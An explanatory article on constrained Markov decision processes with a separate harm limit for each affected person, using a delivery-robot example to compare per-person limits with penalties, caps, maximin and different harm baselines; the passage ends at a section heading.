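# Per-stakeholder cost constraints in constrained Markov decision processes

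## What is a constrained Markov decision process with one limit per person?

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a series of decisions to earn reward while keeping one or more costs under fixed limits. Researchers use CMDPs in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from the outcomes of its own actions, when a high reward alone would not make the agent's behaviour acceptable. The costs can measure any quantity, such as energy, money, collisions or harm to particular people. When they measure harm to particular people, each person the agent can hurt (usually called a stakeholder) has their own cost function and limit, and the agent looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward while staying within every limit.

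Suppose a delivery robot makes one trip per episode (one complete run of the task). Route A is the fastest but harms one resident, person 1. Route B is nearly as fast but harms a different resident, person 2. Route C is slow and harms nobody.

| Route | Reward | Harm to person 1 | Harm to person 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Each person's expected harm (the average over many episodes) must not exceed 1. The units are arbitrary; a harm of 4 might be four minutes of a blocked driveway. A robot trained on reward alone would take route A every time, earn a reward of 10, and cause person 1 four times the allowed harm.

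### States, actions, policies and value

Without the limits, the model is an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP). *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a primer, reduces a learning problem to three signals that pass between an agent and its environment: states, actions and rewards. A state describes the situation, including everything from the past that affects what happens next. An action is something the agent can choose to do in that state. After the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to the next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a reward r(s, a).

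A policy, π, gives the probability π(a | s) that the agent takes action a in state s, for every state and action. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same state, while a stochastic one picks randomly according to these probabilities.

Some tasks never end, so the rewards need adding up in a way that gives a finite number. The standard device is a discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, which shrinks each reward according to how late it comes:

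return = r(s_0, a_0) + γ r(s_1, a_1) + γ² r(s_2, a_2) + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 now, 9 one step later and 8.1 two steps later. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10. The value of a policy, V_r(π), is its return averaged over the random starting state, the agent's random choices and the chance events in the environment. The goal in an MDP is to find the policy with the highest value.

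The robot's task is an MDP with one state and three actions. Each episode ends after one step, so discounting has no effect. A policy consists of three probabilities, one for each action, that add up to 1.

### One cost and one limit for each person

For n affected people, add n cost functions. The function c_i(s, a) scores the harm that action a in state s does to person i. Harms accumulate just as rewards do, so V_ci(π) is the expected discounted harm to person i under policy π. With d_i as that person's limit, the CMDP is

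maximise V_r(π) subject to V_ci(π) ≤ d_i for every i = 1, …, n.

The objective does not include the harms. If the limit on person 2's expected harm is 1, two policies with equal reward rank equally, even if one causes person 2 an expected harm of 0.2 and the other 0.9.

The standard reference is Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), which develops the theory for finitely many states and then extends it to infinite state and action spaces. In later work, the index i has no fixed meaning. *LOCU* (Lim and Yoo, 2026), which presents a method for training policies under several constraints at once, uses exactly the formulation above, with speed, collisions and resource use as example costs. The mathematics is the same if i indexes people.

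Many papers write each constraint as a floor on utility instead of a limit on harm. Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025), in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, require V_ci(π) ≥ b_i, where c_i is a utility and b_i is the floor. Negating the harm and the limit converts one form into the other, so for person 1, route A has a utility of −4 and the floor is −1. Papers that use utilities between 0 and 1 also shift and rescale the utilities and the floor. Route A then gives person 1 a utility of 0, the other two routes give 1, and the floor is 0.75. The same policies satisfy the constraints in all three versions.

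### The occupancy measure turns the problem into a linear programme

The best policy can seem hard to find because the chance of harm depends on products of the policy's probabilities. If a policy makes a robot turn into a lane with probability p and, once there, cut across a garden with probability q, the chance of harm to the gardener is p × q. In longer tasks, the product has more factors.

The remedy is to solve for something else. Instead of the probability of each action, take the share of time that the policy spends on each state-action pair, with later time counting for less:

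x(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)

This is the occupancy measure (Altman's term is occupation measure). The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. Crossing the garden is now a single number, x(lane, cross), and the expected reward is a weighted sum of such numbers:

(1 − γ) V_r(π) = Σ_{s,a} x(s, a) r(s, a)

The same holds for each person's harm, with c_i in place of r. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the constraint is linear in the occupancy measure but not in the policy.

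Not every table of shares belongs to a policy, since a robot cannot spend half its time in a garden that it never enters. The time spent in a state has to match the time flowing into it, from the start of the episode and from earlier states:

Σ_a x(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} x(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′) for every state s

Here μ(s) is the probability of starting in s. Any non-negative numbers that satisfy these equations are the occupancy measure of some policy. The objective is linear, the flow equations are linear, and each person contributes one linear inequality:

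Σ_{s,a} x(s, a) c_i(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ) d_i

A problem of this form is a linear programme, and standard software solves it in time that grows polynomially with its size. Szepesvári (2020), in the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, counts |S| + 1 + n linear constraints for |S| states and n cost limits. Mahajan's lecture notes *Linear programming formulation* (2026) list the ease of adding constraints as a benefit of the approach. His programme for a CMDP with one limit is the one for the ordinary MDP with one more line. Each additional person therefore adds one inequality and leaves the rest of the programme unchanged. This count assumes that the harms and transition probabilities are known and that the states are few enough to list.

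Dividing each action's share by the total for its state recovers the policy: π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σ_a′ x(s, a′). In a state that the policy never reaches, the denominator is zero and any choice will do, as Tercan and Ozay (2025) note in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. The same division shows that the agent doesn't need a memory. Applied to the occupancy measure of any policy, including one that uses the past, it gives a policy that depends only on the current state and has the same occupancy measure, hence the same reward and the same harm to everyone. Szepesvári gives the proof and credits the result to Altman.

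### Solving the robot's problem by hand

With one state and one step, the occupancy measure is just the three route probabilities, x_A, x_B and x_C. The linear programme is

maximise 10x_A + 8x_B + 2x_C

subject to 4x_A ≤ 1, 4x_B ≤ 1, x_A + x_B + x_C = 1, and no probability below zero.

Substituting x_C = 1 − x_A − x_B turns the reward into 2 + 8x_A + 6x_B. Both coefficients are positive, so the reward is highest when x_A and x_B are as large as the limits allow, which is 0.25 each. Route C takes the remaining 0.5. The reward is 2.5 + 2 + 1 = 5.5, and each person's expected harm is exactly 1.

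Adding the limits one at a time shows the effect of each. With no limits, the robot's reward is 10. With only person 1's limit, the robot can take route A on just a quarter of trips and takes route B on the rest, which lowers the reward to 8.5 and causes person 2 an expected harm of 3. Adding person 2's limit moves half of all trips onto route C and lowers the reward to 5.5.

These limits apply only to average harm. Person 1 suffers a harm of 4 in one episode out of four and none in the other three. Liu, Xu and colleagues call such constraints soft because they allow an outcome far above the threshold if it is unlikely enough.

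### Why the best policy is a lottery

The only deterministic policy within both limits is to take route C every time, for a reward of 2. Drawing lots earns 5.5. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, but a CMDP may not, as Liu, Yang and Vaswani (2025) note in a footnote in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model*. The amount of randomising needed is limited. If a linear programme has a solution, it has one at a corner of its feasible region, and a corner solution has no more positive entries than the programme has constraints. Here the constraints are one flow equation per state and one inequality per person, so each person adds at most one extra action to the policy, counted over all states together. The robot has one state and two people to protect, so it needs at most three routes, and it uses all three.

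Lotteries can be hard to defend. Szepesvári concedes that choosing what a customer sees on a website at random raises questions of accountability and reproducibility, and person 1 may well ask the same questions on a morning when the lottery picks route A. But ruling out lotteries can reduce reward, and it also makes the problem harder to solve. Even checking whether any deterministic policy meets a set of limits is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently for all large problems.

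The proof reduces the Hamiltonian cycle problem, deciding whether a network of N points contains a round tour that visits every point exactly once, to such a check. The points become states, the links become actions, and each departure from the starting point earns a reward of 1. A deterministic policy that follows a full tour collects a total discounted reward of 1 + γ^N + γ^(2N) + … = 1/(1 − γ^N), and a shorter loop collects a different total. An upper and a lower limit together force the total to equal 1/(1 − γ^N), so any deterministic policy that meets both limits follows a full tour.

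The best policy in a CMDP also depends on where episodes begin, whereas in an ordinary MDP one policy can be best from every starting state. Suppose half of the robot's trips began at a second depot, from which only route C is open. At the first depot the robot could then take routes A and B with probability 0.5 each and never take C, and each person's expected harm would still be 0.5 × 0.5 × 4 = 1. This is possible because the limit covers the average over all trips, and the half that start at the second depot are harmless. If the mix of starting states changes, the CMDP has to be solved again to find the new best policy. Tercan and Ozay therefore derive bounds on how much the best attainable reward can change, which let an operator judge whether the old policy is still good enough.

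### The feasible set and the Slater margin

The policies that keep every limit make up the feasible set. Their occupancy measures form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents, because finitely many linear equations and inequalities define the set. For the robot, all possible lotteries fill a triangle when x_A is plotted against x_B. Each person's limit cuts off part of the triangle with a straight line, leaving a square with sides of 0.25. The reward is linear, so it reaches its maximum at one of the square's four corners.

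| Route probabilities (A, B, C) | Reward | Harm to person 1 | Harm to person 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25, 0, 0.75 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 0.25, 0.75 | 3.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 1 |

Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that, for agents with several rewards, the combinations of rewards that safe policies can reach also form a convex polytope. Their proof also requires randomised policies.

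The usual measure of how much room the limits leave is the Slater margin. For a given policy, find the person whose harm comes closest to the limit (or overshoots it most) and note the gap. The margin ζ is the largest such gap that any single policy achieves:

ζ = max_π min_i (d_i − V_ci(π))

Buckley and colleagues define the same quantity in floor form. If the robot always takes route C, it leaves a gap of 1 for both people. No policy can leave a larger gap because harm cannot fall below zero, so ζ = 1. The most rewarding policy leaves no gap because it uses up both limits.

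When ζ is above zero, some policy stays strictly under every limit. This is the Slater condition, which both Li and colleagues and Lim and Yoo assume. It also keeps the Lagrange multipliers, the weights that many training methods put on each person's harm, from growing without bound. If route C were closed and both limits were raised to 2, ζ would be 0 and the condition would fail. Only an even split of the robot's trips between A and B would satisfy both people, and even the slightest underestimate of either harm would put someone over the limit. When ζ is negative, no policy can satisfy everyone.

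Liu, Yang and Vaswani's description of ζ as a measure of the size of the feasible region is fair only if the costs share a scale. If route A caused a harm of 40 instead of 4, person 1's limit would allow it on one trip in forty and the robot's square would shrink to a tenth of its area, but ζ in the original units would still be 1. With each person's harm rescaled to run from 0 to 1, ζ drops from 0.25 to 0.025.

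It also matters whether the agent knows a strictly safe policy or only that one exists. If it knows one before learning starts, the algorithms of Li and colleagues keep it within every limit from the first episode on, with high probability. If it has to find one first, it breaks the limits during the search, but the total excess stays bounded however long the training runs. Li and colleagues suggest a cautious rule-based controller as the starting policy for a self-driving car. The delivery robot can start with route C.

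## How does a limit for each person differ from a penalty on total harm?

Limits are not the only way to keep an agent from hurting people. A designer can instead subtract the harm from the reward, with a weight w for the amount of reward that one unit of harm cancels. The agent then maximises

V_r(π) − w Σ_i V_ci(π)

Penalizing total harm gives an ordinary MDP with a changed reward, so standard training methods apply and some deterministic policy is always optimal. But the penalty doesn't limit the harm to any one person. Enough reward can offset any amount of harm, and 4 units count the same whether one person bears them all or four people bear one each.

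### Rewarding an agent for what it leaves to others

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, work this idea out in detail. Their agent finishes its own task first, and others then use the same environment. The agent does not know who they will be or what they will want. It has a list of possible value functions, where V(s′) is the return that a later user could expect if the agent leaves the environment in state s′, and a probability P(V) for each. At every step the agent earns α_1 times its own reward. When it reaches a final state s′, it also earns

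γ α_2 Σ_V P(V) V(s′)

The paper calls α_1 and α_2 caring coefficients. The agent ignores its own reward if α_1 = 0 and ignores everyone else if α_2 = 0.

Instead of averaging over the possible value functions, a worst-case variant gives the agent the lowest V(s′) among those with nonzero probability, which guards against rare disasters. A no-negative-change variant replaces V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s_0), where s_0 is the starting state (one of many possible baselines). The agent then loses reward for making things worse but gains none for making them better. If the agent can tell people apart, each person can have their own coefficient α_i, or the agent can receive only the weighted return of whoever ends up worst off. A follow-up by Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, suggests a compromise in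 which people with lower expected returns get larger coefficients.

A small example in the 2021 paper shows how much these variants can differ. Six agents each want to play with a doll and then leave by their own door, and each step gives them a reward of −1. Agent 1 goes first and decides where to leave the doll. If it is rewarded with the others' average return, it leaves the doll near most of them, which hurts agent 6 but helps the others more. In the worst-case variant, it chooses the spot that minimizes the distance to the farthest agent. In the no-negative-change variant, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would hurt agent 6.

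Even the no-negative-change variant allows some such trades. Alamdari and colleagues remark that the best policy may still cause negative side effects and do "just enough good to counterbalance them". The good must offset the harm within the same value function. If each value function belongs to one person, an agent can break something of yours and compensate you, but it cannot compensate your neighbour instead. If a value function represents a whole group, the agent can offset harm to one member by benefiting another.

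The main experiments take place in a grid world modelled on Minecraft. Two agents each have to make a box, which requires wood, a hammer and the only key to the factory. When α_2 is zero, the first agent leaves with the key, so the second can never finish. When α_2 is positive, the first agent returns the key on its way out. At higher values, it leaves the key by the entrance for the second agent and carries extra wood and a hammer to the factory, which considerably reduces its own reward. The sum of the two agents' rewards peaks at a middle value of α_2.

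When both agents act at the same time, the optimal policy changes at two exact values:

| Caring coefficient α_2 | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/90 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| between 1/90 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Returning the key leaves the first agent 1 worse off and the second 90 better off, so the first agent returns it only when the penalty coefficient is above 1/90. When the coefficient is above 1, the first agent lets the second use the key first, which leaves the first 8 worse off and the second 8 better off. The coefficient is an exchange rate between the two agents' losses, and a designer who doesn't know the stakes can easily set it wrong. A coefficient of 0.01, for example, is positive but below 1/90, so the second agent is still stranded.

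The conference version of *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) adds experiments in a shared kitchen. In one, the agent's cooking leaves traces of peanut. An agent that plans only for its own future use wipes the kitchen down, and the next cook, who has an allergy, cannot use it. An agent that considers the next cook's needs takes one more step to disinfect it. In another experiment, the agent uses one step to turn on an oven it doesn't need, which saves the next cook two steps.

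These results show two advantages over a set of limits. The designer does not have to list the people affected, and the agent has a reason to help them as well as to avoid harming them. The paper also lists three weaknesses. If the value functions are wrong, the agent may do harm while earning reward for consideration. It may delay finishing its task to avoid a negative final reward. Different people's returns may also be on very different scales.

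*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) describes an earlier method with the same structure. An agent estimates another's value by working out what it would expect in the other's position, then maximises a weighted average of that estimate and its own value. The paper calls this a utilitarian ethic. In simulation, a robot sharing a room with a cat harmed the cat less often as the weight on the robot's own value fell. The robot also took longer to learn to stay safe, because a harmed cat leaves the room and no longer endangers the robot.

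### The delivery robot under three rules

With a penalty w on total harm, route A scores 10 − 4w, route B scores 8 − 4w and route C scores 2. The robot always takes A when w is below 2 and always takes C when w is above 2. When w is 2, A, C and every mixture of the two score the same. No value of w leads to the policy that separate limits produced. A later section discusses this failure of fixed weights.

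A cap on total harm is closer than a penalty to a limit for each person. Suppose the expected total harm to both people must not exceed 2, the sum of their separate limits. Each trip on A or B causes 4 units of harm in total, and A has a higher reward than B, so the robot takes A half the time and C the other half.

| Rule | Route probabilities (A, B, C) | Reward | Harm to person 1 | Harm to person 2 |
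|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total harm, w below 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Penalty on total harm, w above 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Cap of 2 on total harm | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Limit of 1 for each person | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 1 |

The cap and the separate limits allow the same total harm. The policy under the cap earns 0.5 more reward and puts all the harm on person 1, who suffers twice the harm their own limit allows.

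Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, argue that such concentration matters in its own right. They imagine two policies that each do 1 unit of harm to 1,000 people out of 100,000. Most of us would judge the policies very differently, despite their equal totals, if one harmed people at random and the other harmed only members of one poor minority. They keep the sum and add a fixed penalty whenever the average harm to some group, named in advance, exceeds the population's average by more than a set margin. A group may be a single person. With a margin of 0.5, the robot's half-A, half-C policy would incur the penalty, because person 1's harm of 2 is 1 above the average. But the penalty depends only on how people's harms differ from the average. A robot that splits its trips evenly between A and B does 2 units of expected harm to each resident and does not incur the penalty,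 though both residents are at double their limit.

The same paper discusses a healthy man, Billy, whose organs could save five dying patients. Adding up everyone's utility favours killing him. A limit on harm to Billy forbids it however many patients are waiting, since their gains do not appear in his constraint. (This assumes that the patients' deaths from their own illnesses do not count as harm by the hospital. If they did, the patients' limits would conflict with his.)

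A penalty also leaves the level of harm unknown until training ends. *AdaFair-MARL* (2025) trained teams of agents to share work evenly. Tripling a fixed penalty on uneven workloads, from 10 to 30, moved the average score on a fairness index from 0.43 to 0.47, well within the spread of the results. The paper's method instead adjusts the penalty during training toward a target that the designer sets for the index. With a target of 0.85, workloads were significantly fairer than under the fixed penalties and the teams still completed 86% of their tasks. With targets of 0.75 and 0.55, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

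### Separate limits need no common unit of harm

Recording the harm to person 2 in seconds instead of minutes changes the constraint from 4x_B ≤ 1 to 240x_B ≤ 60, which the same lotteries satisfy. In general, for any positive k, k V_ci(π) ≤ k d_i holds exactly when V_ci(π) ≤ d_i, so each person's harm can have its own unit without changing the feasible set or the best policy.

A penalty on total harm, by contrast, depends on the scale used for each person's harm. With w = 1, routes A, B and C score 6, 4 and 2, so the robot takes A. If the scale for person 1's harm doubles, A's score drops to 2 and the robot takes B every time. The change of units moves all the harm from one resident to the other. A cap on total harm also depends on these scales: after the doubling, the robot takes B half the time instead of A. The penalty's effect depends on the scale of the reward too. If all the robot's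 rewards doubled, the weight at which it stops taking A would rise from 2 to 4, while separate limits would still give the same lottery.

A designer also cannot discover the right scale by watching how people behave. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) explain that doubling a person's reward function leaves that person's own best policy unchanged, so behaviour cannot reveal which version is true, but it can change the policy that maximises the sum over everyone. They use voting methods that do not depend on scale. In one of these, a group with x% of the people can veto x% of the policies, measured by volume in the space of occupancy measures. One person out of two can then veto the half of all policies that they like least, but one person out of a hundred can veto only 1%. An individual's veto therefore weakens as the group grows, while a fixed limit d_i does not.

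The usual way to make people's values comparable before summing them is to normalise, and the choice of method affects the outcome. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) averages stakeholders' preferences about who should receive a heart. It first scales each person's weights so that their squares add up to 1, and mentions scaling the weights themselves to add up to 1 as an alternative. If one person cares only about the first of two criteria and another cares about both equally, the averaged weights favour the first criterion by about 2.4 to 1 under the first method and 3 to 1 under the second.

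The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sorts rules by which comparisons between people they require. A utilitarian sum requires *unit comparisons*, such as whether a change helps one person twice as much as it hurts another. Maximin, which ranks outcomes by how the worst-off person fares, requires *level comparisons*, such as whether one person is worse off than another. A head-count rule, which counts the people below a threshold, requires only *zero comparisons*, which show whether each person is above or below their own threshold. Per-person limits require the same comparisons as a head-count rule, but the count must be zero.

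Multiplying all of a person's harms by one number is safe, but squaring them changes how a rare large harm compares with a frequent small one in the average. Someone also has to choose each limit d_i, and giving both residents a limit of 1 treats them equally only if their units mean the same thing. Once the units and limits are chosen, separate limits remove the need to trade one person's harm against another's.

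### Maximising the worst-off person's outcome

Like separate limits, maximin protects individuals rather than limiting total harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* describes it as putting absolute priority on the worst-off. If the robot applied maximin to harm alone, it would always take route C, however much reward the other routes offered, because any use of A or B leaves somebody worse off. Separate limits give that kind of priority only to people whose limits would otherwise be exceeded, and let the robot maximize reward within those limits.

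Maximin, applied to the gaps between people's harms and their limits, finds the policy that makes the smallest gap as large as possible, and that gap is the Slater margin. Solving a CMDP instead finds the policy with the highest reward among those that keep each person's harm within their limit.

A softer maximin weighs the worst-off person's harm against reward, as in the worst-off variant of *Be Considerate*. That variant looks at the state in which each episode ends. Since each trip harms at most one resident, the worst-off person's harm equals the total harm, and the robot behaves as it did under the plain penalty. Applying the idea to average harm over many trips gives a different result. The robot then maximises

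V_r(π) − w max_i V_ci(π)

For w below 0.5, it always takes A. For w between 0.5 and 3.5, it splits its trips evenly between A and B, earning a reward of 9 and causing each person an expected harm of 2, which is twice the limit. For w above 3.5, it always takes C.

This version also needs a common scale. If person 1's harm is measured in minutes and person 2's in seconds, person 2 counts as the worst off unless the robot takes route A more than sixty times as often as route B.

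### Objections to separate limits

An agent with limits has no reason to reduce harm that is already below them, and it would never preheat an oven for a stranger. The natural remedy is to keep the limits and add a penalty inside them:

maximise V_r(π) − w Σ_i V_ci(π) subject to V_ci(π) ≤ d_i for every i

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, recommend penalties for soft preferences and constraints for non-negotiable requirements, and the designer here has both. If the weight w is below 1.5, the robot's policy doesn't change. Between 1.5 and 2, route B is no longer worth its harm, so the robot takes A on a quarter of trips and C on the rest. Above 2, it takes only C. The penalty still needs a common unit, and when w is between 1.5 and 2, person 1 bears all the remaining harm. But a badly chosen weight can never make the robot exceed anyone's limit. Radiation protection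 has worked this way for decades. *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (ICRP, 2007) keep dose limits for individuals and also require optimisation, which means keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable within those restrictions.

The total harm that the limits allow also grows with the number of people. With a limit of 1 each, two residents can suffer a total of 2, and a thousand residents can suffer a total of 1,000. A designer who cares about the total can cap it as well. This adds one more linear inequality, and only that inequality needs a common unit of harm. With a cap of 1.5 added to the two limits, the robot takes A on 25% of trips and B on 12.5%. Its reward is 4.75, and the harms are 1 and 0.5. Shrinking both limits by a quarter instead also lowers the total to 1.5, without a common unit. Each person then suffers 0.75, and the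 reward is slightly lower, at 4.625.

Fixed thresholds are harder to defend when a tiny excess for one person prevents a large gain for others. For example, a limit of 1 rules out a harm of 1.01 whatever the benefit. The encyclopedia entry on social choice calls head-count rules less compelling than maximin or a utilitarian sum, and this insensitivity to the amounts of harm and benefit is a good reason to agree.

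A CMDP at least shows how much each limit reduces the reward. At the solution, the Lagrange multiplier λ_i is the rate at which the best achievable reward rises as person i's limit loosens. Raising person 1's limit by 1 unit would let the robot move a quarter of its trips from C to A, for a gain of 0.25 × 8 = 2, so λ_1 = 2. Similarly, λ_2 = 1.5. If route A carried urgent medicine and its reward were 1,000, λ_1 would be 249.5, and the operator would have good reason to ask whether person 1's limit should move. λ_1 reflects the gain to the patients only if the reward function includes it. Ramirez and colleagues add that loosening a limit visibly changes the problem, whereas lowering a penalty weight has the same effect but can look like routine tuning. Person 1 can contest a rise in their limit from 1 to 1.1 more easily than a new value of the penalty weight w.

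Revising a limit takes time, though, and some decisions can't wait. *Selection of the Best Policy under Fairness Constraints for Subpopulations* (2026) proposes a compromise for choosing among candidate policies. It penalizes a policy for leaving any group below a minimum level rather than rejecting it, so a large enough gain can outweigh a small shortfall. As the penalties grow without bound, the choice becomes the same as under strict minimums. For the robot, finite penalties would be enough. If it were penalized only for average harm above each person's limit, any penalty above 2 per unit for person 1 and above 1.5 per unit for person 2 would produce the same policy as the strict limits. Those two thresholds are the multipliers λ_1 and λ_2.

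## How are one person's harm and limit defined?

In the delivery robot's problem, the harm of 4 and the limit of 1 are assumptions. A real designer has to set both numbers for each person, and training can't correct a mistake in either, because the agent only limits harm as c_i measures it.

Suppose route A does 4 units of harm to person 1 but the designer scores it at 2. The robot then takes route A on half of its trips, and person 1 suffers an expected harm of 2, twice the limit. If the designer misses the harm, the robot takes route A every time. The measured harm is within the limit in both cases. Overestimating the harm protects person 1 but lowers the reward. With a score of 8, the robot takes route A on one trip in eight, and its reward falls from 5.5 to 4.5.

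Training also favours routes whose harm is underestimated. If ten routes earn the same reward and do the same harm, the robot picks the one whose harm is most underestimated, because the limit restricts that route least.

### Scoring harm directly

The simplest c_i is a table or formula that the designer writes by hand. This works best when sensors can measure whatever causes the harm. In *Navigating the Proximity-Safety Balance* (2026), a robot follows one person through a crowd and computes a safety region around every pedestrian. The region's radius is the sum of the robot's radius, the pedestrian's radius and a fixed buffer. The robot also predicts where people will be and enlarges the regions when its predictions are uncertain. The cost at each step is proportional to the deepest intrusion into any region. Defining this cost requires information about people's positions and sizes, but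 not their preferences.

Such measurements can miss harm that depends on a person's point of view. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) gives the example of an automated vehicle that cuts in front of a slower car. The manoeuvre may be objectively safe and still frighten the slower car's passengers. According to the paper, most planners calculate risk from the automated vehicle's perspective or assume it is the same for everyone. A designer who uses either calculation for c_i will limit the wrong quantity for those passengers.

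### Measuring a drop in the person's own value

A designer who can't list every harmful action can start from what the person wants. Let V_i(s) be the return that person i can expect from state s onwards. Then

c_i = max(V_i(baseline state) − V_i(actual state), 0)

Harm is measured against the baseline state, and taking the maximum stops gains from counting as negative harm. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes a family of penalties with this form. Those penalties add up the drops across many sources of value, whereas per-person limits keep each person's drop separate.

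This approach requires knowing much more about the person, since V_i depends on their goals and on what they will do next. Averaging harm over a list of possible value functions, as Alamdari and colleagues do, can leave the real person unprotected. Suppose there is a 25% chance that person 1 works nights, and route A does them 4 units of harm if they do and none if they don't. The average harm is 1, which is exactly their limit, so the robot may take route A every time. If person 1 works nights, they suffer four times their limit. One remedy is to write a separate inequality for each possible value function, which brings route A back down to a quarter of trips.

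Some measures of impact don't model anyone's goals. Krakovna and colleagues' *relative reachability* takes the loss in how easily the agent can reach each state and averages it over all states. But if an action makes only one state in a thousand unreachable, the measure rises by at most 0.001, even if that is the only state in which a resident's front door opens. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, argue that impact measures still need some notion of value, because a change can be good, bad or neutral.

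### Why the baseline matters

One natural baseline is the agent's starting state, but it can mislead when other things change too. Suppose V_1 is 10 at the start, and roadworks outside person 1's house are about to begin or end.

| Event | V_1 if the robot does nothing | V_1 after route A | Harm of doing nothing, against the start | Harm of route A, against the start | Harm of route A, against doing nothing |
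|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadworks begin | 7 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Roadworks end | 14 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

If the roadworks begin, person 1 loses 3 even when the robot stays at its depot, so the robot cannot keep person 1's harm within a limit of 1. If the roadworks end, the robot can cancel all of the resulting improvement for person 1, and the measured harm is still zero.

A starting-state baseline can also lead an agent to interfere with other people. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry diner. The agent could reach its goal in the same number of steps with or without touching the dish. When penalized for departing from the starting state, it took the dish off the belt, because the diner would otherwise have eaten it and made the starting state unreachable.

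The *inaction baseline* is instead the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing. An idle agent then causes no measured harm, since the actual and baseline states are the same. If doing nothing is an available action and every d_i is positive, this baseline, unlike others, guarantees that some policy stays strictly under all the limits and that the Slater margin is at least the smallest d_i.

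The guarantee is useful only if doing nothing is safe. Lindner and colleagues note that an agent driving a car on a highway will probably crash if it does nothing. If harm is measured against inaction, that crash doesn't count as harm to anyone. They suggest a baseline policy that experts know to be safe, but add that designing one can take a long time and is not always feasible. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) treats the default action or policy as an input that the designer must choose. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) uses a default utility, a fixed level on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best.

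Randomness complicates the comparison. Suppose a power cut happens on one day in ten, whatever the robot does, and lowers V_1 from 10 to 0, so that V_1 averages 9 under inaction. If the designer compares each day with that average, an idle robot appears to do 9 units of harm on the day of the cut, or an average of 0.9 per day, which is nearly the whole limit. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) recommends comparing outcomes under the same chance events, so that a power cut in reality also happens in the baseline. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a test environment for side effects, compares the whole distribution of outcomes with and without the agent's actions, which takes a lot of computation.

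### Counting harm from the start or from the last step

The inaction baseline can branch off at the start of the episode or just before the latest action. The second version is called the *stepwise inaction baseline*. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses it to compare Q_i(s, a), the expected return after action a, with Q_i(s, ∅), the expected return after doing nothing for one step, and penalizes the action only if Q_i(s, a) is lower.

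The two versions treat improvements differently. Suppose the robot clears a fallen branch from person 1's driveway, which raises V_1 by 4, and then blocks the driveway, which lowers it by 4. The version that compares the outcome with never having acted counts no harm, because person 1 ends up no worse off. The stepwise version counts a harm of 4, so it protects the improvement once the robot has made it. Krakovna and colleagues found a related problem with penalties for any departure from the baseline, including improvements. An agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put it back to be smashed, as it would have been without the agent.

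The stepwise version has the opposite fault when an agent prevents the harm its own action would have caused, because it still counts that harm. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that opens a front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise penalty for opening the door is the same whether or not the agent closes it afterwards. With a per-person limit, the agent would use up part of the owner's allowance even if it closed the door and the vase never fell.

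The stepwise comparison can also miss delayed harms. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt and it breaks two steps later, the vase is still intact when that action is compared with doing nothing. By the time it breaks, it is also on the belt in the baseline, so the measured harm is zero. Krakovna and colleagues fix this by simulating what would follow from both states if the agent did nothing more. If an intact vase is worth 1 at each step and a broken one 0, the discounted average with γ = 0.9 is 1 for the baseline and (1 − γ)(1 + γ) = 0.19 for the actual state. The harm of putting the vase on the belt is therefore 0.81.

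The choice of baseline also changes what the limit d_i means. With γ = 0.9, a permanent loss of 4 adds up to 40 if the agent compares every state with a baseline from the start of the episode, but the stepwise version counts it once. A designer who changes the baseline therefore has to reconsider d_i.

### Learning the cost from people's behaviour

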